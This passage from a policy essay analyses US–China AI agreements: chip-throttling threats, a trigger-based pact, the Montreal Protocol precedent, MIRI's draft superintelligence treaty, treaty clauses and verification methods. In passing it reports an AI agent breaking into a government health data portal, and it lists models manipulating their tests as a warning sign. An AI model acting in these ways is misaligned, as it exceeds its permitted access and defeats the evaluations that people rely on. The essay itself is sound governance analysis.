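Suppose that $v$ is 0.5 and that China thinks a deal would cut the risk from 20% to 10%. The deal is then worth 0.45 to China. If China has a 30% chance of catching up, refusing is worth 0.52, so it refuses. If throttling reduces that chance to 10%, refusing is worth 0.44, so it accepts.

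The result changes if China thinks the risk is small. If it believes a deal would cut the risk only from 2% to 1%, it accepts second place only when its chance of catching up is about 1% or less, which would require nearly perfect throttling.

Better terms would work in both cases. If the deal let China narrow the gap, so that its position was worth 0.7 instead of 0.5, China would accept even if it had a 30% chance of catching up alone. (All these numbers are invented.) The United States would have to give up part of its lead. A threat can therefore replace a concession if China already fears the technology, but it works poorly on a government that doesn't.

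Retaliation is the most obvious risk. China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and the suspension was due to expire in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. China also threatened countermeasures over the November chip rules, and at the end of November it announced export controls on some advanced robots and their parts. If the United States restricts chip exports and China restricts mineral exports, both economies suffer. The AI talks, which grew out of the trade talks, could also end if the trade truce does.

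The threat may also be too weak. In *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* (2026), Bloomfield and Gordon write that important technology leaks to China and that the controls reduce American companies' incentive to invest. Bessent says Chinese buyers are still ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, and Trump has said that if America won't sell China chips, "they'll make them themselves". Every year China spends making its own chips weakens the threat, so the United States may have more leverage now than later.

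A threat also works only if the other side can avoid the punishment by agreeing. The United States announced its latest restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, without asking China to slow its AI development in return. China gains nothing by accepting a deal if it expects Washington to tighten the controls, or to relax them, whatever China does. Trump has suggested that America might sell Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, and his Treasury and Commerce departments have disagreed about how tight the controls should be. To use throttling as Goldstein and Salib want, the US government would have to say which controls it would lift in exchange for what, and keep to that.

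A deal made under threat might not last either. China could sign, build up its own chip supply, and leave once America had nothing more to withhold.

### A pact that does not need trust

Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard Kennedy School fellow who previously ran Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks the two governments should stop arguing about speed. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) accepts the one-sided burden objection and applies it to China too, which has a strong reason to defect if it suspects American laboratories of continuing their work in secret.

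Her solution is to agree in advance on when to brake. The two governments don't need to share views on privacy, censorship or military AI. They need a list of warning signs and a list of development steps that would slow or pause when the signs appear, before anyone reaches the dangerous capability itself. The signs could include:

- a rapid rise in how much AI research AI systems do by themselves
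- more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities
- unusual jumps in the use of compute
- ways of training that make it much harder for people to see what a system is doing.

Wagman argues that an agreement can work without perfect verification, as long as cheating is easy enough to detect and penalized heavily enough that each government does better by complying. This is a direct reply to R Street, which treats the difficulty of verification as a reason to sign nothing. If a government expects to gain 10 from cheating and to lose 30 when caught, a one-in-three chance of being caught means that cheating will at best break even on average. But the gain could be enormous if a short lead in AI proved decisive, and then no realistic penalty would be large enough to deter cheating.

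The pact would place no burden on its parties until a warning sign appeared, which makes it easier to accept than a permanent limit on the speed of AI development. A government that thinks the danger is remote should expect the burden to be small.

The problem of second place returns once a sign appears, though, because the leader will probably reach it first. If only the United States has to stop, China will close the gap and Americans will object. If both have to stop, China will be stopping while it is behind, which Goldstein and Salib expect it to refuse. As a compromise, each country could stop at the same level of capability, so that China could continue until it reached the sign itself. This would amount to a ceiling, and the United States would have to accept that its lead was temporary.

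Monitoring under a US–China agreement would also miss warning signs in other countries. That might not matter for the first year or so, but after that the two governments would want to know how much AI research was being done by AI systems in places such as Abu Dhabi.

### The countries that nobody consulted

Trump's phrase "the two of us" would worry governments elsewhere. One of the incidents that made an AI hotline seem urgent took place in Australia, where an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal. The new channel connects Washington and Beijing and, as announced, does not require either to warn Australia.

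Gong says European countries do not want to be left out of discussions on AI governance and have grown warier of decisions Washington takes alone. In late November, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, and his Chinese counterpart, Wang Yi, issued a joint statement in Beijing supporting a role for many states and the United Nations in governing military AI. That position is hard to reconcile with guardrails that two presidents write for everyone. China signed the statement a week after Xi met Trump, so it appears to be keeping both the multilateral option and a deal with Washington open.

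A bilateral limit could help or harm third countries. If the United States and China slowed down, everyone would be safer from the accidents the limit prevented, and developers elsewhere could catch up without having promised anything. Third countries would then be in a better position than the parties. Their position would be much worse if the parties protected themselves by withholding chips, because a developer in Brazil or Indonesia would have to live with a limit that its government had no say in and never accepted.

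Some of these governments can resist. The Netherlands has no laboratory close to the frontier, but the Dutch company ASML makes machines that the most advanced chip factories need. A bill in the US Congress would tighten restrictions on exporting such machines to China. Berendsen said during his visit that Congress should not pass the bill and that export controls were for his country to decide. Washington and Beijing would need Dutch agreement to slow an outsider by controlling who can make advanced chips.

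## Agreements that put costs on non-members: the ozone treaty and a draft superintelligence treaty

Withholding AI chips from a country outside an agreement would slow its AI development and might persuade its government to join. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, used trade restrictions to encourage countries to join, and 163 had ratified it within ten years. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published a draft agreement that would withhold AI chips from non-members and allow military attacks if that failed. Both agreements try to reverse the one-sided burden by making a state worse off outside the agreement than inside it.

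### Climate limits that spared developing countries

Governments were due to meet in Kyoto in December 1997 to agree on limits on greenhouse gas emissions. They had already decided that the limits would apply only to industrialised countries. The other 129 countries in the talks, including China, India, Brazil and South Korea, would take on no new duties.

The US Senate objected in advance, voting 95 to 0 on 25 July for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997). The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997) opposes signing any agreement that limits industrialised countries' emissions unless developing countries also accept scheduled limits "within the same compliance period". It also opposes any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. The senators expected developing countries' emissions to overtake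 rich countries' as early as 2015, and they warned of job losses and "trade disadvantages".

This was the same objection about one-sided burdens, but it concerned jobs instead of security. China and India would belong to the treaty but have no limits of their own, so in practice they would be non-members.

The resolution wasn't binding, as a newspaper article reprinted in the Congressional Record's *Volume 143, Number 107* (1997) noted, but a treaty needed two-thirds of the Senate, and none could get that after such a vote. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. The Heritage Foundation's *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen* says this was because Kyoto violated the resolution. The economist Scott Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, gives a partly overlapping reason, which is that the United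 States was concerned about what economists call leakage, among other things. Leakage happens when only some countries cut their emissions and industries that burn a lot of carbon move to the others, whose emissions then rise.

Barrett thinks that a climate treaty has to attract broad participation, make its parties comply and require large cuts. In his view, Kyoto did none of these. China and India joined because it required nothing of them, and Russia joined because it received more emission rights than it needed. By 2005 Canada was about 30% above its target, and its government had given up on meeting it. The American refusal to ratify also weakened the terms for everyone else, because Canada and Japan then demanded generous credit for carbon absorbed by their forests before they would ratify.

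Offering to do more if others did the same hadn't worked either, and countries lost nothing by turning down such offers. In 1992 the European Community proposed a carbon tax on condition that other rich countries adopted one, and dropped it when they refused. At Kyoto the Europeans offered a 15% cut in emissions on similar terms and ended up with 8%.

### How the Montreal Protocol treated outsiders

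The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy ozone, especially the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that were common in refrigerators, aerosols and foams when the treaty was drafted. Its first version required a 50% cut in the main CFCs by 1998. Its treatment of non-members and poorer members had three parts.

The first was trade. As adopted in 1987, the Montreal Protocol's *Article 4* (UN Environment Programme) gave each party a year to ban imports of CFCs from non-members. Within three years the parties would list products containing CFCs, and most parties would then stop importing those from non-members too. Industrialised parties could at first keep selling CFCs to non-members, but from 1993 they had to count those sales as their own consumption. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains that this gave exporters a reason to persuade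 their customers to join.

The amended version, also published as UNEP's *Article 4*, bans the exports from 1 January 1993. Parties must also discourage exports of CFC technology and give no new subsidies or credit for CFC factories in non-member states. But a non-member can avoid the trade bans without joining if it submits its data and a meeting of the parties finds that it fully complies with the limits.

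The second part was extra time for developing countries. Under UNEP's *Article 5* of 1987, a developing country that used less than 0.3 kg of the chemicals per person each year could delay its cuts by ten years, as long as it stayed below that level. Industrialised parties could slightly exceed their own production limits to supply these countries, so that they wouldn't need new CFC factories.

The third was a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs, which the parties agreed to create in London in June 1990. A negotiating draft from UNEP also called for the best available substitutes to reach these countries quickly, on "fair and most favourable conditions".

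China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Their membership mattered because at 0.3 kg per person, a country of a billion people could use 300,000 tonnes a year. Both had made clear they wouldn't sign without financial help. The threat of import bans had existed since 1987 and hadn't persuaded them to join, which suggests that the money did. But both also joined before the export ban of 1993, which would have cut them off from foreign supplies. The dates fit either explanation, and the two governments may well have cared about both.

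The Montreal Protocol would arguably have passed the Senate's 1997 test. Although it gave developing countries later deadlines, it set a cap for them from the start and a schedule for the cuts to follow. The Senate objected to Kyoto because it gave developing countries no schedule at all.

### Why staying out stopped paying

Barrett argues that the Montreal Protocol succeeded because its trade measures created a tipping point. As more countries joined, the market left to non-members shrank until they had little choice but to join, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

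A small model, adapted from one of Barrett's, shows how this works. Suppose there are $N$ countries, and each gains $g$ from trading the controlled goods with each of the others. Members don't trade these goods with non-members. Joining costs a country $c$, after subtracting what it gains from its own cuts. If $z$ other countries have already joined, a country that stays out loses its trade with those $z$ members. If it joins, it pays $c$ and loses its trade with the remaining $N-1-z$ outsiders. So it should join when

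$$gz > c + g(N-1-z),$$

which is the same as

$$z > \frac{N-1}{2} + \frac{c}{2g}.$$

If there are 100 other countries and joining costs a country as much as losing its trade with 20 of them, the tipping point is 60. Until that many others have joined, a country does better outside, and existing members are tempted to leave. Above 60, every remaining country does better inside. A fund or a ten-year delay lowers this cost and brings the tipping point closer to 50. Real countries differ in size, so the members' share of the market matters more than their number. In 1987, American industry alone used a third of the world's CFCs.

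The model assumes that members will cut off the trade. Barrett uses a dispute over steel to show why this matters. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The European Union then prepared its own tariffs on products such as Florida citrus, timed for the year before a presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the American tariffs before the European ones began. The threat worked because nobody doubted that the Europeans would carry it out.

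Barrett distinguishes two uses of trade restrictions in a climate treaty. A border tax can cancel the advantage foreign firms get from facing no emissions limits, but their governments can still benefit from others' efforts without contributing. Harsher restrictions can punish a country for staying out. He doubts that governments would carry out punishments severe enough to matter, or that others would accept them as legitimate, and he recommends separate agreements for different gases and industries, each enforced in the way that suits it. In a January 2024 article listed on Project Syndicate's *Scott Barrett* page, he and others still recommend narrow, binding agreements modelled on Montreal.

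Barrett's case for Montreal is strong, but the treaty had advantages besides its trade measures. Before the treaty, American companies argued that no affordable substitutes existed, and they had $128 billion of equipment that relied on CFCs. Then in 1986 DuPont, the largest American producer, announced that it could sell alternatives in volume within five years, given the right incentives. The OECD found that many industries later gave up CFCs faster or more cheaply than anyone had predicted. In the model's terms, the cost of joining, $c$, turned out to be small, so weak trade measures could have been enough. Barrett's evidence doesn't show what they would achieve where that cost is high.

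### What members of the MIRI draft would give up

Joining an AI agreement would mean giving up much more than joining the ozone treaty did. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It says that superintelligence built with present methods could well lead to human extinction, and acknowledges that the agreement would give up America's lead in AI.

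Article IV would ban any training run that uses more than $10^{24}$ calculations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, used about three times that many. For runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ calculations, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Members could still use existing models but could do little further training on them. Special permission would be available for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

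Article V would require members to move every chip cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared buildings that inspectors can visit, within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private owners would be affected. That many chips could perform $10^{22}$ calculations in about a week but would need two years to perform $10^{24}$. Other articles provide for tracking new chips as they leave the factory (VI), checking what the chips are used for (VII) and banning research that would make advanced AI cheaper to train (VIII).

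A state could leave the draft treaty only after 12 months' notice. Under Article XV, it would first have to remove or disable, under supervision, its large clusters and chip-making machines. The authors say this goes beyond the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties. The requirement addresses the concern that a member could use the agreement to build up its chip supply and then leave.

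### What outsiders would face

Article I reserves supervised AI chips for members. Article VI sets a presumption against selling AI chips or chip-making machines to non-members. It also requires permission to sell non-members any other chip made with a 28-nanometre or more advanced process, which would cover the main processors in practically every new phone and laptop. A strict coalition could therefore cut an outsider off from much of modern electronics as well as from AI.

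The table compares the two agreements' treatment of outsiders and their benefits for members:

| | Montreal Protocol | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Imports from outsiders | Banned for the chemicals and listed products containing them (Article 4) | No automatic ban, but trade restrictions are a possible response (Article XII) |
| Exports to outsiders | Banned for the chemicals (Article 4) | Presumption against AI chips and chip-making machines; other advanced chips need permission (Article VI) |
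| Benefits for members | Ten-year delay for poorer members (Article 5) and a fund for their extra costs | Supervised use of AI chips (Articles VI and VII), with the budget paid by council members, at first the US and China (Article III) |
| An outsider that keeps to the limits | Can be exempt from the trade bans (Article 4) | No general exemption |
| An outsider that carries on | Continued trade bans | Sanctions, then sabotage, seizure or military attack as a last resort (Article XII) |

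In a post answering the objection that non-members would overtake members, MIRI adds incentives that are not in the articles. Members could ban AI services from countries outside the agreement, so that careless foreign companies couldn't undercut their own. Like Barrett's border tax, this would remove a commercial advantage. Richer members could also help poorer ones with technology and monitoring costs.

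MIRI also addresses a form of leakage in which researchers move to countries where their work is still allowed. Article VIII would forbid members from funding, teaching or otherwise assisting banned research, and MIRI would apply this rule to members' citizens abroad. It wants researchers who break the ban to risk arrest even if they have moved to a non-member state. It would also fund safer work for former AI developers, which would make them more expensive for outsiders to hire.

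Non-members could still rent chips in member states over the internet, but inspectors would check that they weren't training banned models. The paper mentions that members could also end this access. Members would do better to keep it, at least at first, because an outsider that rents supervised chips has less reason to build its own, and the access gives members something to withdraw later.

### How far the comparison with ozone holds

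In one respect AI is better suited to trade measures than CFCs were, because many countries could make CFCs but very few can make the best AI chips. American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the great majority of these chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the processors, only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, and three companies in South Korea and the United States dominate the memory market. If the states where these companies are based all joined, along with China, practically all trade in advanced chips would be with members. Those few members would be enough to reach the tipping point, because any other country would lose almost no chip trade by joining and almost all of it by staying out.

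Other differences make the AI version harder. CFCs had cheap substitutes, but members of the MIRI draft treaty would have only existing AI to use in place of more advanced systems. A country that kept making CFCs gained some sales but no military power. A government that expects superintelligence to bring permanent dominance may accept almost any loss of trade to get it, especially if it thinks MIRI's fears are exaggerated.

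The two treaties also differ in how many non-members they could have and still work. Ozone loss depends on the total amount of chemicals in the air, so a few small non-members could do only limited harm. By MIRI's reasoning, one careless superintelligence project anywhere could kill everyone. MIRI hopes for at least as many members as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191. But India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside that treaty, and North Korea left it and did the same. MIRI would consider a similar record for superintelligence a disaster, so its draft includes more than trade measures.

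Trade measures would mainly delay outsiders. On the draft's assumptions, an outsider with 1,000 H100s could reach $10^{24}$ calculations in about 12 days, but a run a thousand times larger would take 32 years. If training methods improved threefold each year, as they have in the past, then after five years it could match the result of that larger run in about seven weeks. With so few chips, an outsider couldn't run many experiments, so its methods would probably improve more slowly. Its chips would also wear out. MIRI expects that such a state would need many years to overcome the coalition's advantage. But MIRI wants a halt that could last decades, so denying chips might not be enough even against a weak outsider.

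Members might also tire of the policy. The ozone treaty gave chemical companies a new market in substitutes. By contrast, the MIRI draft would let chipmakers keep selling to members, but its ban on large training runs would remove much of members' demand for chips, making sales to outsiders more tempting. Barrett's doubt about whether governments will carry out costly punishments applies here. The United States has already struggled to keep its chip controls on China consistent.

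### Outsiders with chip factories or nuclear weapons

If Taiwan, the Netherlands or South Korea stayed out, the coalition would lose control of a part of the supply chain that it needs. They could therefore negotiate good terms for joining, although none of them could easily manage alone, since each depends on the others and on American technology. Taiwan is a special case because Beijing would object to its joining as a state. The authors suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound and accept inspections, as it already does for nuclear material. That would work much like the Montreal Protocol's exemption for non-members that comply.

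China is a far harder case because it can make its own chips and could sell them to other countries outside the agreement. In the model, those countries would then lose much less by staying out, so the tipping point would move further away. The authors consider China's participation essential, and they think a halt by the United States alone might gain about six months. The design therefore doesn't solve Amodei's problem, in which democracies slow down and China doesn't.

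An outsider with nuclear weapons could make the last steps in Article XII too dangerous to use. The draft's precedents for those steps are the Stuxnet cyberattack and the 2025 Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, and the American-led bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. North Korea does, and it faced sanctions, which the authors admit weren't enough to stop it. If the outsider were Russia, an appeal to the UN Security Council, which the draft lists among the measures to try before force, would also fail because Russia has a veto there.

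MIRI compares the danger of one superintelligence to that of "a mass thermonuclear exchange." If the two are equally dangerous, a government should attack a superintelligence project only if it thinks the project is more likely to cause a catastrophe than the attack is to start a nuclear war. A government that puts the project's risk at 2% would rarely attack a nuclear power, and a nuclear-armed non-member would know that. The threat of attack becomes believable only if members are visibly very afraid of superintelligence. MIRI concedes that even then, members that doubt they can stop such a project may abandon the agreement and join the race.

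Russia, however, has nuclear weapons, but its chip industry falls far short of what it would need. Withholding chips might therefore hold it back for years without an attack. Only an outsider with both chip factories and nuclear weapons would leave the coalition unable to cut off its chip supply or attack it safely, and today that means China or the United States.

### Objections to imposing limits on non-members

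Refusing to trade has plenty of precedent. Shepherd (2014) points out in *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla* that the conventions on endangered species and hazardous waste, like the Montreal Protocol, restrict trade with non-members. Governments already withhold nuclear materials and advanced chips from countries they distrust. An outsider may resent such a ban, but the ban imposes no legal duty on it.

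Article XII lets a member act against a non-member for exceeding the treaty's limits, although a treaty normally binds only the states that accept it. Under Article II, any unauthorised training above those limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. Under the draft, a country that had never signed could therefore become a target for training a model smaller than DeepSeek-V3.

To justify this, the authors cite the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and argue that states may have to act first because the danger develops quickly. But Article 51 refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and governments have long disagreed about how far it allows a state to strike before an attack. Training a model is much further from an armed attack than massing troops on a border. The authors' precedents show that states sometimes bomb foreign weapons programmes, but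 not that doing so is lawful.

Under the draft, members also promise not to treat a measured attack under Article XII as an act of aggression. This could keep the peace among members, even if one member's data centre were hit. A non-member has made no such promise and could respond with force.

The paper replies that states will defend themselves against a threat of this size whatever a treaty says, and that writing the rules down is safer because outsiders will then know what to expect and members will find it harder to abuse the power. Article XII requires credible evidence and a proportionate response, and normally calls for sanctions and diplomacy first. The attacker must publish its reasons and stop once the threat is over, and it may not seize territory or overthrow the government.

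These limits are useful but weakly enforced. Any member can attack without asking the others first, and the Executive Council reviews the attack afterwards. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus. If one of them carried out an unjustified attack, it could apparently block a finding against itself.

Other governments are also likely to object to a council on which two countries that built the strongest AI systems themselves decide which AI everyone else may build. The authors say this arrangement reflects who has power over AI, and that an agreement with few decision-makers can react faster. They would let the council grow and expect nearly all states to join once those states understand the danger.

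They don't think the political will exists yet, so they also describe a slow approach that starts with joint declarations and information exchanges between Washington and Beijing. The incident channel of September 2026 resembles these early steps. The limits and chip controls would come much later. A slow start is easier to accept, but a government that planned to stay out could spend those years buying chips.

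A second version of the draft, in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, gives the council 15 seats and lets it decide most matters by majority. Five seats go to the permanent members of the Security Council, including Russia, and members elect the other ten. This would give many more governments a reason to join and make it harder for Washington or Beijing to excuse its own attack. It would also let other countries outvote both of them on how to police American and Chinese data centres. No version works unless both join, so a council that outsiders find fairer could undermine the agreement by leading one of them to stay out.

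## Treaty clauses and verification that could reduce the asymmetry

The wording of an AI agreement can also protect its parties from outsiders. Suppose A and B agree that neither will train a model with more than $10^{27}$ calculations, roughly the largest run A can now manage. A has 50% of the world's AI compute and B has 30%. C, the outsider, has 12%, and eight smaller countries have 1% each. These figures are invented.

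C has a little under a quarter of A's compute, so it is about two doublings short of the ceiling. At the rates used earlier for developers outside a US–China agreement, C would reach the ceiling in about 16 months if it got no more chips, or in about seven if its chips and methods improved as fast as American laboratories' have. The clauses would have to work within that time.

### An entry-into-force threshold measured in compute

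A threshold set as a share of the world's compute can spare A from carrying the burden alone while B hesitates. It can also stop C from blocking the agreement, as any of 44 states can block the nuclear test ban. The exact share matters a great deal:

| Share needed | Who has to ratify | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | A alone, or all the others without A | Nobody acting alone |
| 75% | A and B | A or B |
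| 85% | A and B, plus either C or five small countries | A or B, or C together with four small countries |
| 90% | A, B and C | A, B or C |

At 75%, neither A nor B has to hold back without the other, and C can't stop them.

The result also depends on whether negotiators count chips by the owner's country or by location. Suppose A's companies keep a fifth of their chips in data centres in the smaller countries. A and B then have 80% of the total if chips are counted by owner, but only 70% if they are counted by location, in which case the agreement never takes effect.

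If A and B stopped adding chips under the treaty and C doubled its stock within a year, A and B's combined share would fall to 71%. If the treaty lapsed whenever that share fell below 75%, C could end it by buying chips, so the threshold should apply only at the start.

The first binding international treaty on AI takes effect once enough signatories have ratified it, regardless of how much compute they have. It comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, at least three of them members of the organisation, have ratified it (Council of Europe, 2024). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States and Britain. Only the EU has ratified, in May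 2026. If Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino did the same, the convention would take effect without the United States. This low threshold makes a veto almost impossible, but it doesn't protect members from a powerful country that stays out.

### An accession clause

C's government might later decide to join, perhaps after an accident. Without an accession clause, A and B would have to renegotiate the treaty to let C in.

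The Council of Europe convention is open to non-members, but some can join more easily than others. The United States, Japan, Argentina and eight other non-members that helped to draft it can sign and ratify it. Any other non-member has to wait until the convention is in force and then get an invitation, which needs the consent of every party, according to a note by the Council of Europe (2025). The invitation lapses after five years. China took no part in the negotiations (Hoxtell, 2025, *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*), so any single party could block it from joining.

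If A and B copied this rule, either could exclude C over an unrelated dispute, and both would keep bearing the burden. They would do better to admit any country that declares its chips, accepts inspectors and stays within the ceiling.

However, automatic admission can reward delay. If the agreement also freezes each party's stock of chips at its level on joining, C would gain by doubling its stock first. The parties could prevent this by fixing C's allowance at the 12 units it had when they signed, and requiring it to give up any excess. But the more C built in the meantime, the more it would have to give up, and the less likely it would be to join. Trade restrictions on non-parties would help, because C would lose trade while it waited.

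Another way to attract C is to require less of members. Hoxtell describes a choice in the Council of Europe talks between precise duties (depth) and many members (breadth). Germany, France and several other EU countries preferred a widely acceptable text to an ambitious one that few governments would accept. The United States, Canada, Japan and Britain also wanted flexibility, especially about private companies. The resulting convention leaves out national defence, lets parties exempt work that protects national security, and mostly does not cover research on systems not yet available for use. A company could train a far stronger model without coming under it. Parties therefore give up almost no capability by joining, but the convention does little about the dangers of frontier AI.

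*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, by Villalobos and Maas, suggests a compromise in which members accept general duties in a framework convention and add specific ones later in separate protocols. C could join a framework that covered incident reports and shared tests, while only A and B accepted the protocol containing the ceiling. C would then attend the meetings and might be easier to persuade. But it might also never accept the ceiling and still claim to be a responsible member. Villalobos and Maas acknowledge that many framework conventions have been ineffective, and want one for AI to include strong duties from the start wherever states already agree.

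### Tiered obligations and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Identical duties can be pointless for the eight small countries, which can't train anything near the ceiling, and unfair to C, which is still catching up. Tiered obligations can vary the duties by country or by model.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 divides its members into two classes. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China count as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from all members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, for which the treaty sets no deadline.

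The two classes have caused lasting resentment. India called the treaty discriminatory, refused to join, and later built nuclear weapons. In 2017, 122 countries that were tired of waiting for the five to disarm voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons. Yet nearly all the countries that promised not to acquire nuclear weapons have kept that promise, so a treaty can survive much resentment if most members gain from it.

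If the AI agreement let A and B train frontier models under supervision and forbade everyone else to, the eight small countries would lose little. C, like India, would be able to build what the treaty denied it and would have no prospect of joining the permitted group. If the negotiators announced a qualifying date in advance, C would also have a reason to rush a large training run before it.

Treaty obligations that depend on the model being trained formally treat all countries equally. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty of this kind. Anyone training a model above a compute threshold would face audits of the model and of the developer's information security and risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

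The threshold still determines who bears the burden. If each country's largest possible training run is proportional to its compute, B could train with $6 \times 10^{26}$ calculations, C with $2.4 \times 10^{26}$ and each small country with $2 \times 10^{25}$. Audits above $10^{25}$ would cover every member. Audits above $10^{26}$ would exempt the small countries but cover A, B and, if it joined, C. At $5 \times 10^{26}$, C would be exempt even if it joined. Scholefield and colleagues report that proposals for international agreements mostly use low thresholds, from $10^{21}$ to $10^{25}$. The EU's AI law uses $10^{25}$, and President Biden's executive order on AI used $10^{26}$.

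Because the treaty is conditional, it places little burden on its parties beyond the audits until auditors find something alarming. But Scholefield and colleagues also describe how poor the tests are. Britain's AI safety institute has said that evaluations can't certify a system as safe. Righetti, a researcher whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous skill is probably safe, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that answers biology questions correctly may not be able to help a beginner make a weapon. The treaty's effect therefore depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. If A's companies have to show that a model is safe, A may have to pause soon, while C catches up. If the auditors have to show that it is dangerous, A may not pause until it is too late.

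Some proposals avoid giving any country special privileges by moving the most dangerous work into a shared institution. In Tolga Bilge's proposal, only a joint laboratory could train models using more than $10^{23}$ calculations, and even it could not exceed $2.5 \times 10^{25}$. C might accept that, since it would no longer be in second place. A would have to give up its lead, so it may refuse.

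### An escalator clause for AI

The escalator clause directly targets the one-sided burden. A and B could set up a joint panel to estimate, every three months, how many months C is from reaching the ceiling. If the estimate is three months or less, A and B would consult for 30 days and may then double the ceiling. In 1938, the naval powers took nearly five months to raise their limit, which would be long enough for C to reach the ceiling in this example.

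If the parties doubled the ceiling, C would need another three to eight months to catch up, depending on how fast it improves. But they adopted the ceiling because they feared the models that could be trained above it. If they think that models trained with $10^{28}$ calculations would be too dangerous for anyone to build, they can double the ceiling only three times, to $8 \times 10^{27}$. On these numbers, the clause would give them between 10 and 24 months. After that, they would need another way to slow C, or an agreement with it.

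False alarms are another problem. Suppose C slows down too and stays seven months away, and the panel's estimates have a standard error of two months. Each review would then have about a 2% chance of producing an estimate of three months or less. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 24% with monthly reviews and about 9% with quarterly reviews. Less frequent reviews cause fewer false alarms but leave less time to react to a real alarm.

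A panel that looks only at C's released models may overestimate how fast C can advance once the parties stop. If C resembles China, which by ChinaTalk's estimate would be about twice as far behind without drafting, the panel will count progress that C borrowed from A and B. If the parties then raise the ceiling and release stronger models, C can borrow from those too, and the next alarm will come sooner. A trigger based on C's chips and original research would avoid this cycle, though A and B would find chips and research harder to measure than public models.

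At least one company already has a similar exception. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows it to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them, according to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026). OpenAI can decide this alone, whereas A would at least have to convince B that C was catching up. B may be easy to convince, though, if it also wants a higher ceiling.

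### Review, expiry and withdrawal

A fixed compute limit allows more capable models as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, the rate used earlier, $10^{27}$ calculations will achieve a year from now what takes $2.8 \times 10^{27}$ today. Scholefield and colleagues mention one proposal to revise the limit at least once a year, at a meeting in Geneva, and other researchers' argument for revising it as often as every couple of months. A and B could instead agree on a formula that lowers the limit automatically unless both object. Such reductions would keep the allowed capabilities roughly constant, but A and B would have to keep restricting themselves further while C benefited from every new method.

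An expiry date limits how long A and B can lose ground to C. If the agreement ends after two years unless both renew it, either can leave without violating it. But as the date approaches, each will suspect the other of preparing to race. The agreement could also lapse with nothing to replace it, as New START did in 2026.

The length of the withdrawal notice period is a harder choice. The Council of Europe convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty each require about three months' notice, while the draft superintelligence treaty requires 12. A long notice period protects A from B, because B can't leave and start a huge training run within weeks, but it also binds A if C speeds up. At the faster rate, C would pass the ceiling seven months into a 12-month notice period, and A couldn't respond for the remaining five.

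A and B could require 12 months' notice before withdrawing, or 30 days if the joint panel confirms that C is within three months of reaching the ceiling. B would then have an incentive to exaggerate C's progress whenever it wanted to leave quickly. Both governments should therefore have to agree on the finding, even though A could then delay B's departure by disputing it.

### Checking the parties

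None of these clauses would be worth much if A couldn't tell whether B was keeping to the ceiling. The fullest survey of the methods is by Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They assume that governments are seriously committed and that any cheater is a well-funded state. The table gives their view of how ready each method was:

| Method | What it can show | How ready it was in 2024 |
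|---|---|---|
| Chip declarations, checked by inspectors or at the factories | How many chips a party has | Could start at once, but depends on stopping smuggling |
| Data-centre inspections, with chip counts and cameras | Whether declared chips are still there | Could start at once if the party lets inspectors in |
| Chips that report their location | Roughly where a chip is, without a visit | Needs new or added parts and better protection against tampering |
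| Records of what chips did, with some of the work run again as a check | Whether a large training run took place | Needs a data centre that both sides trust, which would be hard to create |
| Limits on the data that groups of chips can exchange | That the chips can't efficiently join a large training run | Needs small changes to existing technology, plus physical access |
| A secure processor attached to each chip | Whether the chip is doing what its owner declared | One version could be ready in under two years and fitted to existing chips |

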